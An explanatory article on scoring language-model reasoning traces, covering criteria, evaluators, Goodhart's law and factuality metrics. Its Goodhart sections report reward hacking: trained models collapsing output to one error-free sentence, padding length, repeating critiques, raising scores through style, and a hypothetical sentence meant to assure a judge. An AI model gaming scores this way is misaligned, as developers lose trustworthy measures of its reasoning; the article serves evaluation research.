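# Scoring chain-of-thought quality with a single metric: factuality, validity, coherence, utility and Goodhart's law

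## What is scored, and how a score becomes a target

Most current language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a difficult question. Researchers and developers score this reasoning to report how well a model reasons, to pick the best of several attempts, to choose material for further training, or to reward the model while it trains. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) surveyed the field in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* and found its evaluation practices highly inconsistent. Scoring is difficult partly because people want several different qualities from reasoning, and partly because a model can often raise its score without reasoning any better.

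Suppose a model is asked how much change Maya gets from a £20 note after buying four pens at £3 each. It might write "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 pounds. Maya gets 20 − 12 = 8 pounds back", and then answer 8. The text between the question and the answer is the trace, and each of its two sentences is a step, which gets its own score. Another model might write that 4 × 3 = 14 and then that 20 − 14 = 8, and also answer 8 because its two errors cancel. A test that checks only answers gives both models full marks. The basic reason for scoring traces is that a correct answer does not imply correct reasoning.

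### Criterion, metric and evaluator

The word "score" covers three choices. The criterion is the quality one wants to measure. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in use into factuality (whether a step is true), validity (whether it follows), coherence (whether everything it relies on has already appeared) and utility (whether it helps reach the correct answer). The metric is the procedure that turns a criterion into a number, and the evaluator is the model or program that computes it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) similarly separates a metric's type (one number or several) from its mechanism (code, a language model or a person).

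Keeping the three apart matters because one evaluator can yield quite different numbers. If it scores the steps of a trace 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the mean is 0.63, the lowest score is 0.2 and the last is 0.8. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) needed different rules for two families of open evaluators. They scored a whole trace by its last step score for Skywork, whose step scores estimate the chance of eventual success, and by its lowest for Qwen's evaluator, which locates the first error. Any single number also loses information about long traces in which a model backtracks. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a scalar score cannot distinguish an error the model later corrected from one it left uncorrected.

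### The evaluators that recur

An entailment classifier estimates whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. It can test factuality when the premise is the question or a source document, and validity when the premise is the earlier steps. These classifiers take little compute to run because they are small networks, typically with millions of parameters rather than the billions in a language model. Lee and Hockenmaier class them as cross-encoders, because the network processes both texts together, and note that weak language understanding and a short context limit their performance on harder tasks.

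A process reward model (PRM) is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number for each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines that number as an estimate of the probability that the step is correct, given the question and the trace so far. What a PRM measures depends on its training labels. It measures validity if people marked steps as right or wrong, and utility if the labels record how often continuations from a step reached the correct answer, though the output looks the same in both cases. Human labels are expensive, and a low score comes with no explanation of what went wrong.

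An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade a trace or a step. Changing the prompt changes the criterion, so judges are used for all four criteria. The method also works with commercial models whose weights are not public. A judge usually writes its reasons before its verdict, which takes extra time and computation and does not guarantee a sound verdict. Sun, Zuo and colleagues warn in *FACT-E* that a model evaluating its own reasoning may confidently call a trace coherent even when one step does not follow from another. Some systems are hybrids of a judge and a PRM, in which the model first writes a critique and a small trained layer then converts the trace and critique into a number.

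An answer checker compares the final answer with a known correct one, or runs generated code against tests. It ignores the trace, so writing style has little influence on the score, but the score also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. Answer checkers are the usual source of an outcome reward, a training reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such a checker cannot distinguish a rigorous derivation from a guess with a fabricated derivation. It could not distinguish the two pen traces either.

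### Four uses, in order of pressure

A score from any evaluator is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality one cares about. How far it can be trusted depends mainly on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly people or algorithms select traces or train models to raise the score.

Reporting puts the least pressure on a score. Someone runs the evaluator over a set of traces and publishes the average, and no trace changes as a result. The score still comes under some pressure if developers report selectively or tune their models until the published figure looks good.

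Best-of-N selection samples N traces for the same question and keeps the one with the highest score. It is usually compared with majority voting, which samples N traces and takes the most common answer, so it needs no evaluator. Best-of-N still puts pressure on the score, but it doesn't change the model, so the number of samples limits that pressure. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists inference, when a finished model is in use, among the stages at which reward hacking occurs. Reward hacking means raising the proxy while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls.

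Filtering training data goes a step further, because developers train the model on the traces that score above some threshold. Whatever the evaluator scored highly, rightly or wrongly, then becomes more common in the model's output, and a second round of filtering starts from that output.

The greatest pressure comes from using the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes traces, a reward function scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring text more probable. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several traces per question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a fairly small experiment, Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, sampled eight traces per question over 476 updates, for a total of about 15,000 scored texts.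 Each of those scores could change the model's weights, whereas best-of-16 uses the evaluator sixteen times and leaves the weights unchanged.

Rewarding steps is attractive because it gives dense feedback. An outcome reward gives only one number at the end of a long trace and doesn't show which steps earned it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a PRM rewards steps that look plausible rather than steps that are valid, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

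### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down as soon as someone uses it "for control purposes". The familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later generalisation that *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits to Strathern. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimisation. They distinguish four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

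The regressional variant requires only noise in the score. The score equals true quality plus an error, so selecting the highest scores also selects large errors. If an LLM judge grades a thousand traces, the top-scoring trace is probably good, but error has probably raised its score too. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a trace that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is also the mildest variant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to drafting basketball players by height alone and calls it the easiest form to beat, since one can discount a high score in advance. However, its severity depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same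 sum of goal and error and finds only a weak effect when the error is normal. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), score and quality correlate negatively among the top scores. An evaluator that usually makes small errors but occasionally gives nonsense a near-perfect score would behave like this, and a larger N would then make best-of-N worse.

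In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the relationship between score and quality holds over the ordinary range and fails outside it. Strong optimisation leads out of that range, into text of a kind that was rare in the evaluator's training data. Sahoo and Shenk trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward climbed steadily, but accuracy fell from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.072, because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 0.900 to 0.109. The prompt required the answer at the end, and responses had grown until they filled the 256-token limit. Extra length pushes the answer out only once a response reaches that limit. Sahoo and Shenk cannot rule out that the model also learned to avoid committing itself, and their reward was never a good proxy because it contained no term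 for correctness. The result is still a very good example of what happens at the edge of a score's range.

Causal Goodhart arises when an intervention raises the score by a route that bypasses quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate it with length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to use length as a feature, and optimisation against it then yields longer answers that are no better. Phrases such as "let me check this" could work the same way in a trace. Careful traces contain them, but adding the phrase checks nothing. (Manheim and Garrabrant are stricter with the term: merely selecting long traces from a pile would count for them as a worse regressional case, and only writing the length in would be causal.)

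Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of a gain in PRM score came from style. They trained a small model with GRPO on competition mathematics, with a Skywork PRM's score as the only reward, and then had its traces on new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's traces averaged 0.246 and the trained model's 0.641. Rephrasing lowered the trained model's average to 0.472, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it can hardly have come from correct reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems never rose above 3–4%. The experiment shows that a PRM score can rise without any gain in accuracy. But the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were very hard for it, so the result is weaker evidence about a model that can already solve a fair share of its problems.

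In the adversarial variant, a second agent has different goals from the person who set the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant include here the "cobra effect", in which rewarding a metric gives people a reason to find another way of producing it. The name comes from a story from colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A reinforcement-learning reward is this kind of incentive, and no intent to deceive is necessary. When Tiwari and colleagues used Qwen's PRM as the reward, the model's output collapsed to a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The score rose to 1.0 because the sentence contains no error, while accuracy fell to zero.

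Fixing a metric can create a new way to exploit it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques and rewarded for matching the points in human critiques. When the reward measured only recall, meaning how many of the human points the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. When the measure also penalised superfluous critiques, the model eventually repeated identical ones, and its critique reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The developers then added an instruction to check for repetition first. A model could also exploit a judge more deliberately, by adding a sentence to its trace that assures the judge every step has been verified. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models in their experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, but by 2026 Wang and colleagues treated manipulation of judges as an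 established class of reward hacking.

### How a good evaluator goes bad without changing

As an invented example, suppose 10% of a model's traces are sound, and an evaluator passes 90% of the sound traces and 5% of the unsound ones. Most people would call that a good evaluator. Now suppose that training leads the model to write unsound traces in the style that passes, so the evaluator passes 50% of them.

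| Per 1,000 traces | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound traces that pass (of 100) | 90 | 90 |
| Unsound traces that pass (of 900) | 45 | 450 |
| All traces that pass | 135 | 540 |
| Share of passing traces that are sound | 67% | 17% |

Before training, the evaluator helps select sound traces. Sixteen independent samples contain at least one passing trace about 90% of the time, and a passing trace has a 67% chance of being sound, against 10% for a trace picked at random. More samples make it likelier that at least one passes, but they do not raise the 67%. A less obvious problem is that a third of the traces kept by filtering are unsound, so training on them gives the model 45 examples of unsound reasoning that the evaluator accepts. Under reinforcement learning, each of those 45 earns the same reward as a sound trace.

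After training, the pass rate has risen from 13.5% to 54%. A developer who watches only that figure sees a fourfold improvement, although the number of sound traces has not changed. The evaluator has the same weights and threshold as before, and would again score 90% and 5% on the original test set. But the unsound traces are different now, and the 5% was measured on the old ones. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), on judges for AI agents, accordingly treats the false-pass rate as a direct measure of how far a judge has moved towards rewarding form over outcome.

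The example holds the share of sound traces at 10%, though real training might well raise it. If half of the unsound traces pass, that share would have to reach about 53% before a passing trace was as likely to be sound as one at the start.

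## Why there is no agreed single metric

A developer who wants one number for reasoning quality must decide which quality it should measure. A trace can do well on three of the four criteria in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey and fail the fourth. Researchers also use the same words for different criteria, divide traces into steps differently, and want reasoning for different purposes.

### Four criteria and one sum

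A step is factual if it agrees with information from outside the trace, such as the question, a supplied document or general knowledge. It is valid if it follows from the earlier steps without logical or arithmetical errors. Coherence also depends on the earlier steps, which must contain everything the step relies on. Lee and Hockenmaier relate coherence to how informative the text is, since a logically correct step can still leave a reader unable to see where it came from. A step has utility if it makes progress towards the correct answer.

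Maya's purchase shows how these come apart. She buys four pens at £3 each, pays with a £20 note and should get £8 back.

| Trace | Answer | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Maya pays with a £50 note. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12. Her change is 20 − 12 = 8. | 8 | Factuality: she paid with £20 |
| Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 14. Her change is 20 − 12 = 8. | 8 | Validity: 4 × 3 is 12 |
| Her change is 20 − 12 = 8. | 8 | Coherence: nothing explains the 12 |
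| Maya pays with a £20 note. One pen costs £3. Twenty is more than three. | 5 | Utility: the remarks lead nowhere |

An answer checker rejects only the last trace and gives the other three full marks. Averaging the four criteria does not help much either, because if each trace passes three and fails one, all four score 0.75, although a teacher would respond quite differently to a misread question and a multiplication error.

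Real grading is less tidy than the table. A strict judge could find a second fault in the £50 trace, because the first step puts the note at 50 and the last step subtracts from 20. In the trace with 4 × 3 = 14, the next step uses 12, which no earlier step produced, so that trace also has a coherence error. Lee and Hockenmaier give a harder case. If the question says that Albert Einstein died in 1955 and a step says 1965, the step is not factual. If earlier steps established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the same step is invalid. But if the question gives 1955 and a step concludes that he died between 1960 and 1970, the step could be either a misstatement of a fact or a bad inference from it, and the definitions do not settle which.

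REVEAL, a benchmark that tests evaluators on about 3,400 traces with human labels, left this decision to its annotators. Language models did poorly when asked to sort the same steps into factual statements and inferences, with F1 scores below 0.65. (F1 combines the share of relevant items a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Those models were from the GPT-3 and PaLM 2 generation, so current models may well do better, though the Einstein case would remain ambiguous even for a perfect classifier.

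### The same word for different criteria

Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Lee and Hockenmaier, for example, called one criterion "groundedness" in the first version of their survey (February 2025) and "factuality" in the published version (November 2025).

"Coherence" has at least three meanings. In Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, it means that a step's premises have appeared. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) defines a coherent step as one that follows logically from the preceding steps, which is close to what the survey calls validity. *RQEval*, a software package for grading models, measures "local logical coherence", meaning that consecutive steps do not contradict each other. The one-line trace "Her change is 20 − 12 = 8" fails the survey's test but automatically passes the contradiction test because it has only one step. Two developers could therefore correctly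 report opposite coherence results for the same trace.

"Faithfulness" causes more confusion because researchers use it in several senses. In work on answering questions from documents, a faithful sentence is usually one that the documents support, which makes faithfulness a kind of factuality. Sun and colleagues use the word for whether later steps depend on earlier ones, which they test by changing parts of a trace in a controlled way. Other researchers call a trace unfaithful when it reaches the correct answer through a logical error, as the trace with 4 × 3 = 14 does. The word is most useful for describing whether a trace reflects what actually produced the answer, which none of the four criteria measures. If a model recalled the answer to the pens problem from its training data and then wrote a flawless calculation that played no part in producing it, the trace would pass all four criteria.

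"Hallucination" has a similar problem. Some people use it for any false statement, others for any statement that the supplied text does not support, and a few also include faulty inferences. Suppose a trace about Maya's change mentions that £20 notes are made of polymer. This is true, so it isn't a hallucination under the first definition, but it is under the second because nothing in the question supports it. A model's "hallucination rate" can therefore change with the definition, even if its output stays the same.

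These differences matter most when someone compares or reuses results. A developer who reads that a method improves coherence by ten points needs to know which definition of coherence was used. Similarly, if a benchmark puts two kinds of error under one label, an evaluator that catches only one of them will look mediocre at both.

### Where one step ends

People who agree on a criterion can still get different scores for the same text if they divide it into steps differently. Suppose a trace has four sentences in two paragraphs, and one sentence contains an error. Scoring by sentence gives three good steps out of four, for a mean of 0.75. Scoring by paragraph gives one good step out of two, for a mean of 0.5. Treating the whole trace as a single step gives 0.

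The sentence-level mean is also easy to inflate. Adding twelve trivially correct sentences to the same trace raises the mean to 15 out of 16, or 0.94, without fixing the error. Taking the lowest step score avoids this, since the result is 0 however the text is divided. But the lowest score is the same for a trace with one error as for a trace that is wrong throughout.

Step boundaries also affect what an evaluator can check. "Four pens cost £12, so Maya gets £8 back" contains an inference within one sentence. An evaluator that compares each step only with earlier steps will not check that inference, but would if the model had split it into two sentences. Programs are particularly hard to divide into steps. Lee and Hockenmaier note that most code evaluators score the whole program by the share of tests it passes.

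Annotators may also disagree about how to score the steps after an error. Suppose a trace says that 4 × 3 = 14 and then that 20 − 14 = 6. Some annotators would mark the second step wrong because it starts from a false premise, and others would accept it because the subtraction is correct. The mean step score is 0 under the first rule and 0.5 under the second. Dataset builders often avoid the choice, either by labelling only the first error or by asking which of two traces is better. Both methods give usable labels, but neither produces a score that is directly comparable with a step-by-step average.

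### Readers and purposes

An adult who reads "20 − 12 = 8" beside the question will see immediately that 12 is the price of four pens, but a seven-year-old may not, so whether the trace is coherent depends on the reader. Lee and Hockenmaier found no consensus on how much a step may leave out, and they give this as the reason for the shortage of objective coherence metrics.

Human labels show the same dependence. REVEAL sorts the steps on which its annotators disagreed into 13 categories. Frequent categories included world knowledge that some people would not take for granted and names that could refer to more than one thing. Disagreement nearly vanishes when the wording is uniform. In BIG-Bench-Mistake, a set of traces on artificial tasks such as manipulating strings, annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement also depends on difficulty.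 In ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-labelled mathematics traces, all three annotators agreed on 95.9% of correct traces for school problems but on only 47.8% of faulty traces for the hardest competition problems. If people agree on fewer than half of the faulty traces, an evaluator's agreement with any one set of labels is a weak guide to the evaluator's quality.

What the reasoning is for matters as much as who reads it. A customer who asks for Maya's change needs only the answer, 8, but a teacher needs to see the multiplication. A company that must justify a decision to a regulator cares a great deal about misquoted facts, even harmless ones, because a false statement in the record is a problem in itself.

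Long traces make these differences sharper, because recent models often try a route, notice that it fails and start again. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing metrics give low validity and utility scores to an incorrect step that the model later corrects. Whether that is fair depends partly on how one defines reasoning. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define it as a search in which the model uses the results of earlier steps to choose the next step and decide when to stop. They write this as a sequence of states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, where x is the problem and each f is an operation chosen in light of the previous state. The search ends at the first state that meets a stopping condition, so the number of steps cannot be fixed in advance. On this view, a model may have to explore a route before it can reject it, and a metric that deducts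 points for every abandoned route penalises part of the search.

*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, by contrast, adds relevance to correctness and coherence, because a step can be valid and still have nothing to do with the goal. It also warns that optimising correctness alone risks redundant steps. Both positions are reasonable. A metric should probably penalise detours when it scores finished explanations but tolerate them when it scores problem-solving ability, and a single metric cannot do both for the same trace.

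### Whether one evaluator can serve several criteria

The disagreements above would matter less in practice if an evaluator that is good at one criterion were reliably good at the others. Developers often act as if this were true by using one model with one set of training data or one prompt for several criteria. Lee and Hockenmaier tested this assumption in the first version of their survey, using other researchers' published results. For each pair of criteria, they took a range of evaluators and compared how well each did on the two criteria.

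The comparison of factuality and validity used REVEAL, whose traces come from four sets of commonsense questions. The evaluators were an entailment classifier and several LLM judges. Their skill at judging factuality correlated weakly with their skill at judging validity. The classifier was good at factuality but fell more than 10 percentage points behind the judges on validity. This is plausible, because checking a step against a document is much like the entailment task such classifiers are trained on, while checking an inference from several earlier steps can require arithmetic or background knowledge that this training doesn't cover. With so few evaluators, the correlation is only a rough estimate, so the classifier's shortfall is the more useful finding. Several well-known metrics had used off-the-shelf classifiers of this kind to judge validity, and the shortfall suggests that those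 scores deserve less trust than factuality scores from the same model.

By contrast, Lee and Hockenmaier found a high correlation between evaluators' performance on validity and on coherence. They used PRMBench, which contains mathematics traces with nine fine-grained classes of error, and picked contradictions between steps to represent validity and missing premises or conditions to represent coherence. PRMs and LLM judges that were good at finding contradictions were generally good at finding missing premises too. A developer whose evaluator works well for validity therefore has some reason to try it on coherence. However, the evidence covers only mathematics, and a contradiction is just one way for a step to be invalid.

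Validity was less strongly linked to utility than to coherence. PRMs trained on utility labels were significantly worse at judging validity than PRMs trained on validity labels, even with the same base model. This is a problem for the common practice of training a PRM on one kind of label and testing it on the other.

| Pair of criteria | Source of the results | Does skill carry over between them? |
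|---|---|---|
| Factuality and validity | REVEAL, commonsense questions | Weakly |
| Validity and coherence | PRMBench, mathematics | Largely |
| Validity and utility | ProcessBench and best-of-N selection, mathematics | Less than between validity and coherence |

Validity and coherence should remain separate criteria despite their high correlation. The correlation is between evaluators' skill at judging each one, and it would appear even if invalid steps and incoherent steps never occurred in the same trace. A stronger language model tends to be better at most tasks, including these two, just as pupils who are good at algebra are often good at geometry. Lee and Hockenmaier also argue that a high correlation does not make two criteria duplicates, because their definitions still differ.

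The difference matters more when a model is optimised against the metric. Suppose a developer drops the coherence check and rewards traces for containing no contradictions. Writing fewer steps is an easy way to avoid contradictions, so the model could learn to produce only "Her change is 20 − 12 = 8" for every problem of this kind, without explaining the answer. The two error rates may have moved together on ordinary traces, but this reward would make them diverge.

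### Coherence, correctness and the choice of weights

A larger set of criteria appears in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), which tested seven language models on 975 items from four benchmarks. It scored each model on six dimensions, which *RQEval* describes as follows:

- correctness, the share of final answers that are right
- consistency, whether separate runs give the same answer
- robustness, whether rephrasing the question leaves the answer unchanged
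- coherence, in the sense of no contradictions between consecutive steps
- efficiency, which combines correctness with brevity
- stability, whether separate runs produce similar reasoning

Only coherence describes the quality of reasoning within a single trace. Consistency, robustness and stability describe how a model behaves over many attempts, so a model that always makes the same mistake could score highly on all three. The list hardly overlaps with the survey's four criteria, although both are meant to describe good reasoning.

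The main result is a correlation of −0.172 between coherence and correctness, which is not statistically significant. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* concludes that the two are "orthogonal" and that correct answers can come from incoherent reasoning. The pens traces are enough to establish the second claim, but the correlation is not enough to establish the first. Under the usual test, a correlation of −0.172 becomes significant with about 130 data points, so the study must have used fewer. If it used one point per model, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.82 to 0.67, which is compatible with a strong negative relationship, a strong positive one, or none.

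A similar caution applies to the finding that 11 of the 15 pairs of dimensions are independent. The study counts a pair as independent if its absolute correlation is below 0.50, but two measures that correlate at 0.49 still share about a quarter of their variance. Some overlap is also built in because the efficiency score includes the correctness score. The study supports reporting the six dimensions separately but doesn't establish that they measure unrelated things.

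Its result on rankings is more persuasive because it doesn't rely on a claim about independence. DeepSeek-V3 ranked second of the seven models when the weights favoured accuracy, but fifth under weights meant for legal and compliance work. *RQEval* stores the weights in a configuration file, so a user can produce either ranking from the same measurements by editing a few numbers.

Changing the weights alone can cause such a reversal. Suppose model A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for coherence, while model B scores 0.8 for both. If accuracy has weight w and coherence has weight 1 − w, A's total is 0.6 + 0.3w and B's is always 0.8. A scores higher when w is greater than two thirds, and B scores higher when it is smaller. Measuring the models further would not determine the right value of w, because it depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user compared with an incoherent explanation,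 and that differs between a calculator and a legal assistant.

### When one number is enough

There is a good case for counting correct answers and ignoring most of these criteria. Many users want the answer and never read the trace. An answer checker is easy to run, gives the same result every time, and avoids disputes about where a step ends or what a reader can be expected to know. Lee and Hockenmaier acknowledge a debate over whether training stronger reasoning models requires scoring traces, and cite DeepSeek's work on its R1 model.

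Accuracy is also more informative over many problems than over one. The flawed pens traces reach 8 by luck, because their errors don't affect the result. Such luck is uncommon across a thousand new problems with numerical answers, so a model that gets 95% of them right is very probably doing most of the necessary calculation somewhere, whatever its traces look like. Accuracy may be all anyone needs to choose a model for that kind of problem.

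The argument is weaker when a model can be right without working anything out. Guessing alone gives 25% accuracy on questions with four options. Nwadike and colleagues also cite a question from the widely used MMLU benchmark that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could hardly derive it, so the question mostly tests recall. Training data can also make reasoning unnecessary on problems that would otherwise require it. They suggest that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, whereas one that has seen ten thousand may solve the next by following a familiar pattern, and accuracy would not distinguish between the two.

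Their main objection is that accuracy is of little use for diagnosis. If a model says that Maya gets £6 back, it may have misread the price, multiplied badly or subtracted badly, and each fault needs a different fix. This is a strong argument for looking at traces during development, but a weaker one for replacing accuracy in a public comparison, where the reader isn't trying to fix anything and a validity score would introduce the evaluator's own errors.

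A composite score can be defended on similar grounds. A company that has to deploy one model needs a single ranking, and written weights are easier to criticise than an unexplained preference. If one model is better than another on every criterion, it wins under any set of positive weights. Otherwise, a developer can recalculate the ranking over the range of weights that someone might reasonably defend for the task. For example, model B beats model A as long as the weight on accuracy is below two thirds. A legal team that would accept any weight between 0.3 and 0.6 can therefore use the composite to choose B. If the team's range is 0.5 to 0.8, it has to agree on the weight before it can choose a model.

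## Scoring factuality

Factuality has the most literal scoring method of the four criteria. An evaluator lists the claims in a text, looks each one up and reports the share that evidence supports. Researchers developed this method for answers, such as short biographies, and most of what they know about training models on the score also comes from answers. Reasoning traces contain much that no one can look up, so scoring them needs a somewhat different procedure.

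### From a text to a percentage

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) set the pattern that later metrics follow. A language model first splits the text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. A search then retrieves passages from a trusted source, Wikipedia in this paper, and a second model checks whether they support each fact. The text's score is the fraction of its facts that are supported. The overall score for the model being tested is the average over the questions it answered.

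The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won Nobel Prizes in physics and biology" contains four facts. The last is false because her second prize was in chemistry, so the sentence scores 75%. It would score 0 if it were treated as one unit. Min and colleagues chose to score individual facts because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. But their definition gives every fact equal weight, so in a medical answer a wrong date of discovery lowers the score as much as a wrong dose.

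Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the paper also introduced automatic evaluators. The best came within 2 percentage points of the human score for a given model, but that accuracy is for the model's average score, not for individual facts. ChatGPT judged individual facts better, although most of its errors were accepting unsupported facts. A weaker evaluator came closer to the human average because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out. Such an evaluator is good enough for reporting average scores but not for training, where its errors may stop cancelling out.

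SAFE, a 2024 successor, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It also rewrote vague claims so that they made sense alone, and discarded claims it classed as irrelevant. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE still extracted far too many claims. For example, SAFE listed "3.2 is a number" as a claim, and turned one remark about a museum into four overlapping, separately counted claims. Their metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, and uses the neighbouring sentences to work out what words like "he" refer to. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the evaluator.

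VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported whether search results contradict it or are inconclusive, so a true but obscure claim lowers the score as much as an invented one. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that a text contains many false claims. When annotators compared 320 claims with search results, they found that the results supported 55%, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%.

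### Checking the sentences of a trace

This procedure works better on a biography than on a reasoning trace, because some steps in a trace, such as "Wait, let me reconsider", make no factual claim, and a web search is little help in checking others, such as "20 − 12 = 8". Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, therefore score whole sentences of the trace against evidence supplied with the question. They had examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and its reasoning-trained counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, got wrong. The most common cause of R1's wrong answers was an error in the intermediate reasoning, which an outcome reward does not penalise directly.

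Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) uses questions that come with relevant Wikipedia passages. A hallucination-detection model compares each sentence of the trace with the passages. The sentence scores 1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The reward is the mean of these scores, plus 1 if the answer is correct. For example, a trace with a correct answer and four sentences that score 1, 1, 0 and −1 would receive 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

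FSPO also changes which sentences training reinforces. GRPO gives every word of an output the same positive or negative signal. FSPO reverses the sign for a contradicted sentence in an above-average output, so a false sentence becomes less likely even when the answer was right. It also reverses the sign for an entailed sentence in a below-average output.

Li and Ng trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives scores before and after training, in per cent. The first three benchmarks test for hallucination and the fourth tests mathematics.

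| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

Factuality scoring did not produce all of these large gains. The training data combined 2,000 questions with evidence and about 8,000 mathematics problems, for which only correct answers were rewarded. A fairer comparison is with ordinary GRPO trained on the same mixture. FSPO did better than this on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA, and also better than a version that added the factuality reward without reversing any signs. Li and Ng report this comparison only as training curves for one model, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. Accuracy on HaluEval-QA improved with more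 factual data up to 2,000 examples, but 4,000 and 8,000 gave mediocre results.

FSPO's traces were about as long as ordinary GRPO's and had higher factuality scores. The higher scores are unsurprising, since training rewarded factuality. The hallucination benchmarks are more independent evidence, but they grade answers rather than traces. In HaluEval-QA, for example, the model chooses which of two candidate answers is correct. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that scoring traces for factuality can improve answers, but weaker evidence that the traces became more truthful in ways the evaluator could not detect.

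The mean also gives a trace with one entailed sentence the same score as a trace with ten, and every neutral sentence lowers the score. Only the answer reward gives the model a reason to write more than one safe sentence, and that reason disappears when the model can recall the answer without reasoning. A false statement that the model raises only to reject also scores −1, a problem that validity scores share. Entailment evaluators may be open to cruder tricks too. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes a simple way to test for this in summaries, by appending a sentence with no factual content, or one asserting that the source supports the summary, and measuring whether the score changes. A developer could run the same test on traces.

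### Why precision alone is a poor target

Precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. A text with a single true claim has a precision of 100%, while one with 45 true claims out of 50 has 90%, although most readers would learn far more from the second. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right, a text with 50 claims will reach 100% only about once in 200 attempts.

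A model can therefore raise its precision by saying less or by making safer claims. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could earn a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Min and colleagues recognised from the start that their score ignores omissions and recommended reporting it alongside the share of questions a model declines and the average number of facts it gives.

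To address this, VeriScore adapts F1@K from SAFE. Recall R is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall, 2PR/(P + R). With K = 50, the single true claim scores 0.04 and the text with 45 of 50 claims supported scores 0.90. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5, well below GPT-4 Turbo's 95.0. However, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 66.4 when K was 178. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in all models' responses, so K reflects how much models usually write rather than how much a question requires.

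F1@K does not account for relevance, because any supported claim counts towards K. Among earlier metrics, FActScore let human annotators mark a fact as irrelevant, which counted against the model, and SAFE had its relevance check. Song and colleagues dropped that check partly because it also removed claims worth verifying. This was probably right for a metric meant for reporting, but it allowed a model trained to raise its VeriScore to do so with true but irrelevant statements.

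### A reward with three terms

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucination in reasoning models by using VeriScore as a reward, and measured the effect on the model's behavior. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a long reasoning trace first.

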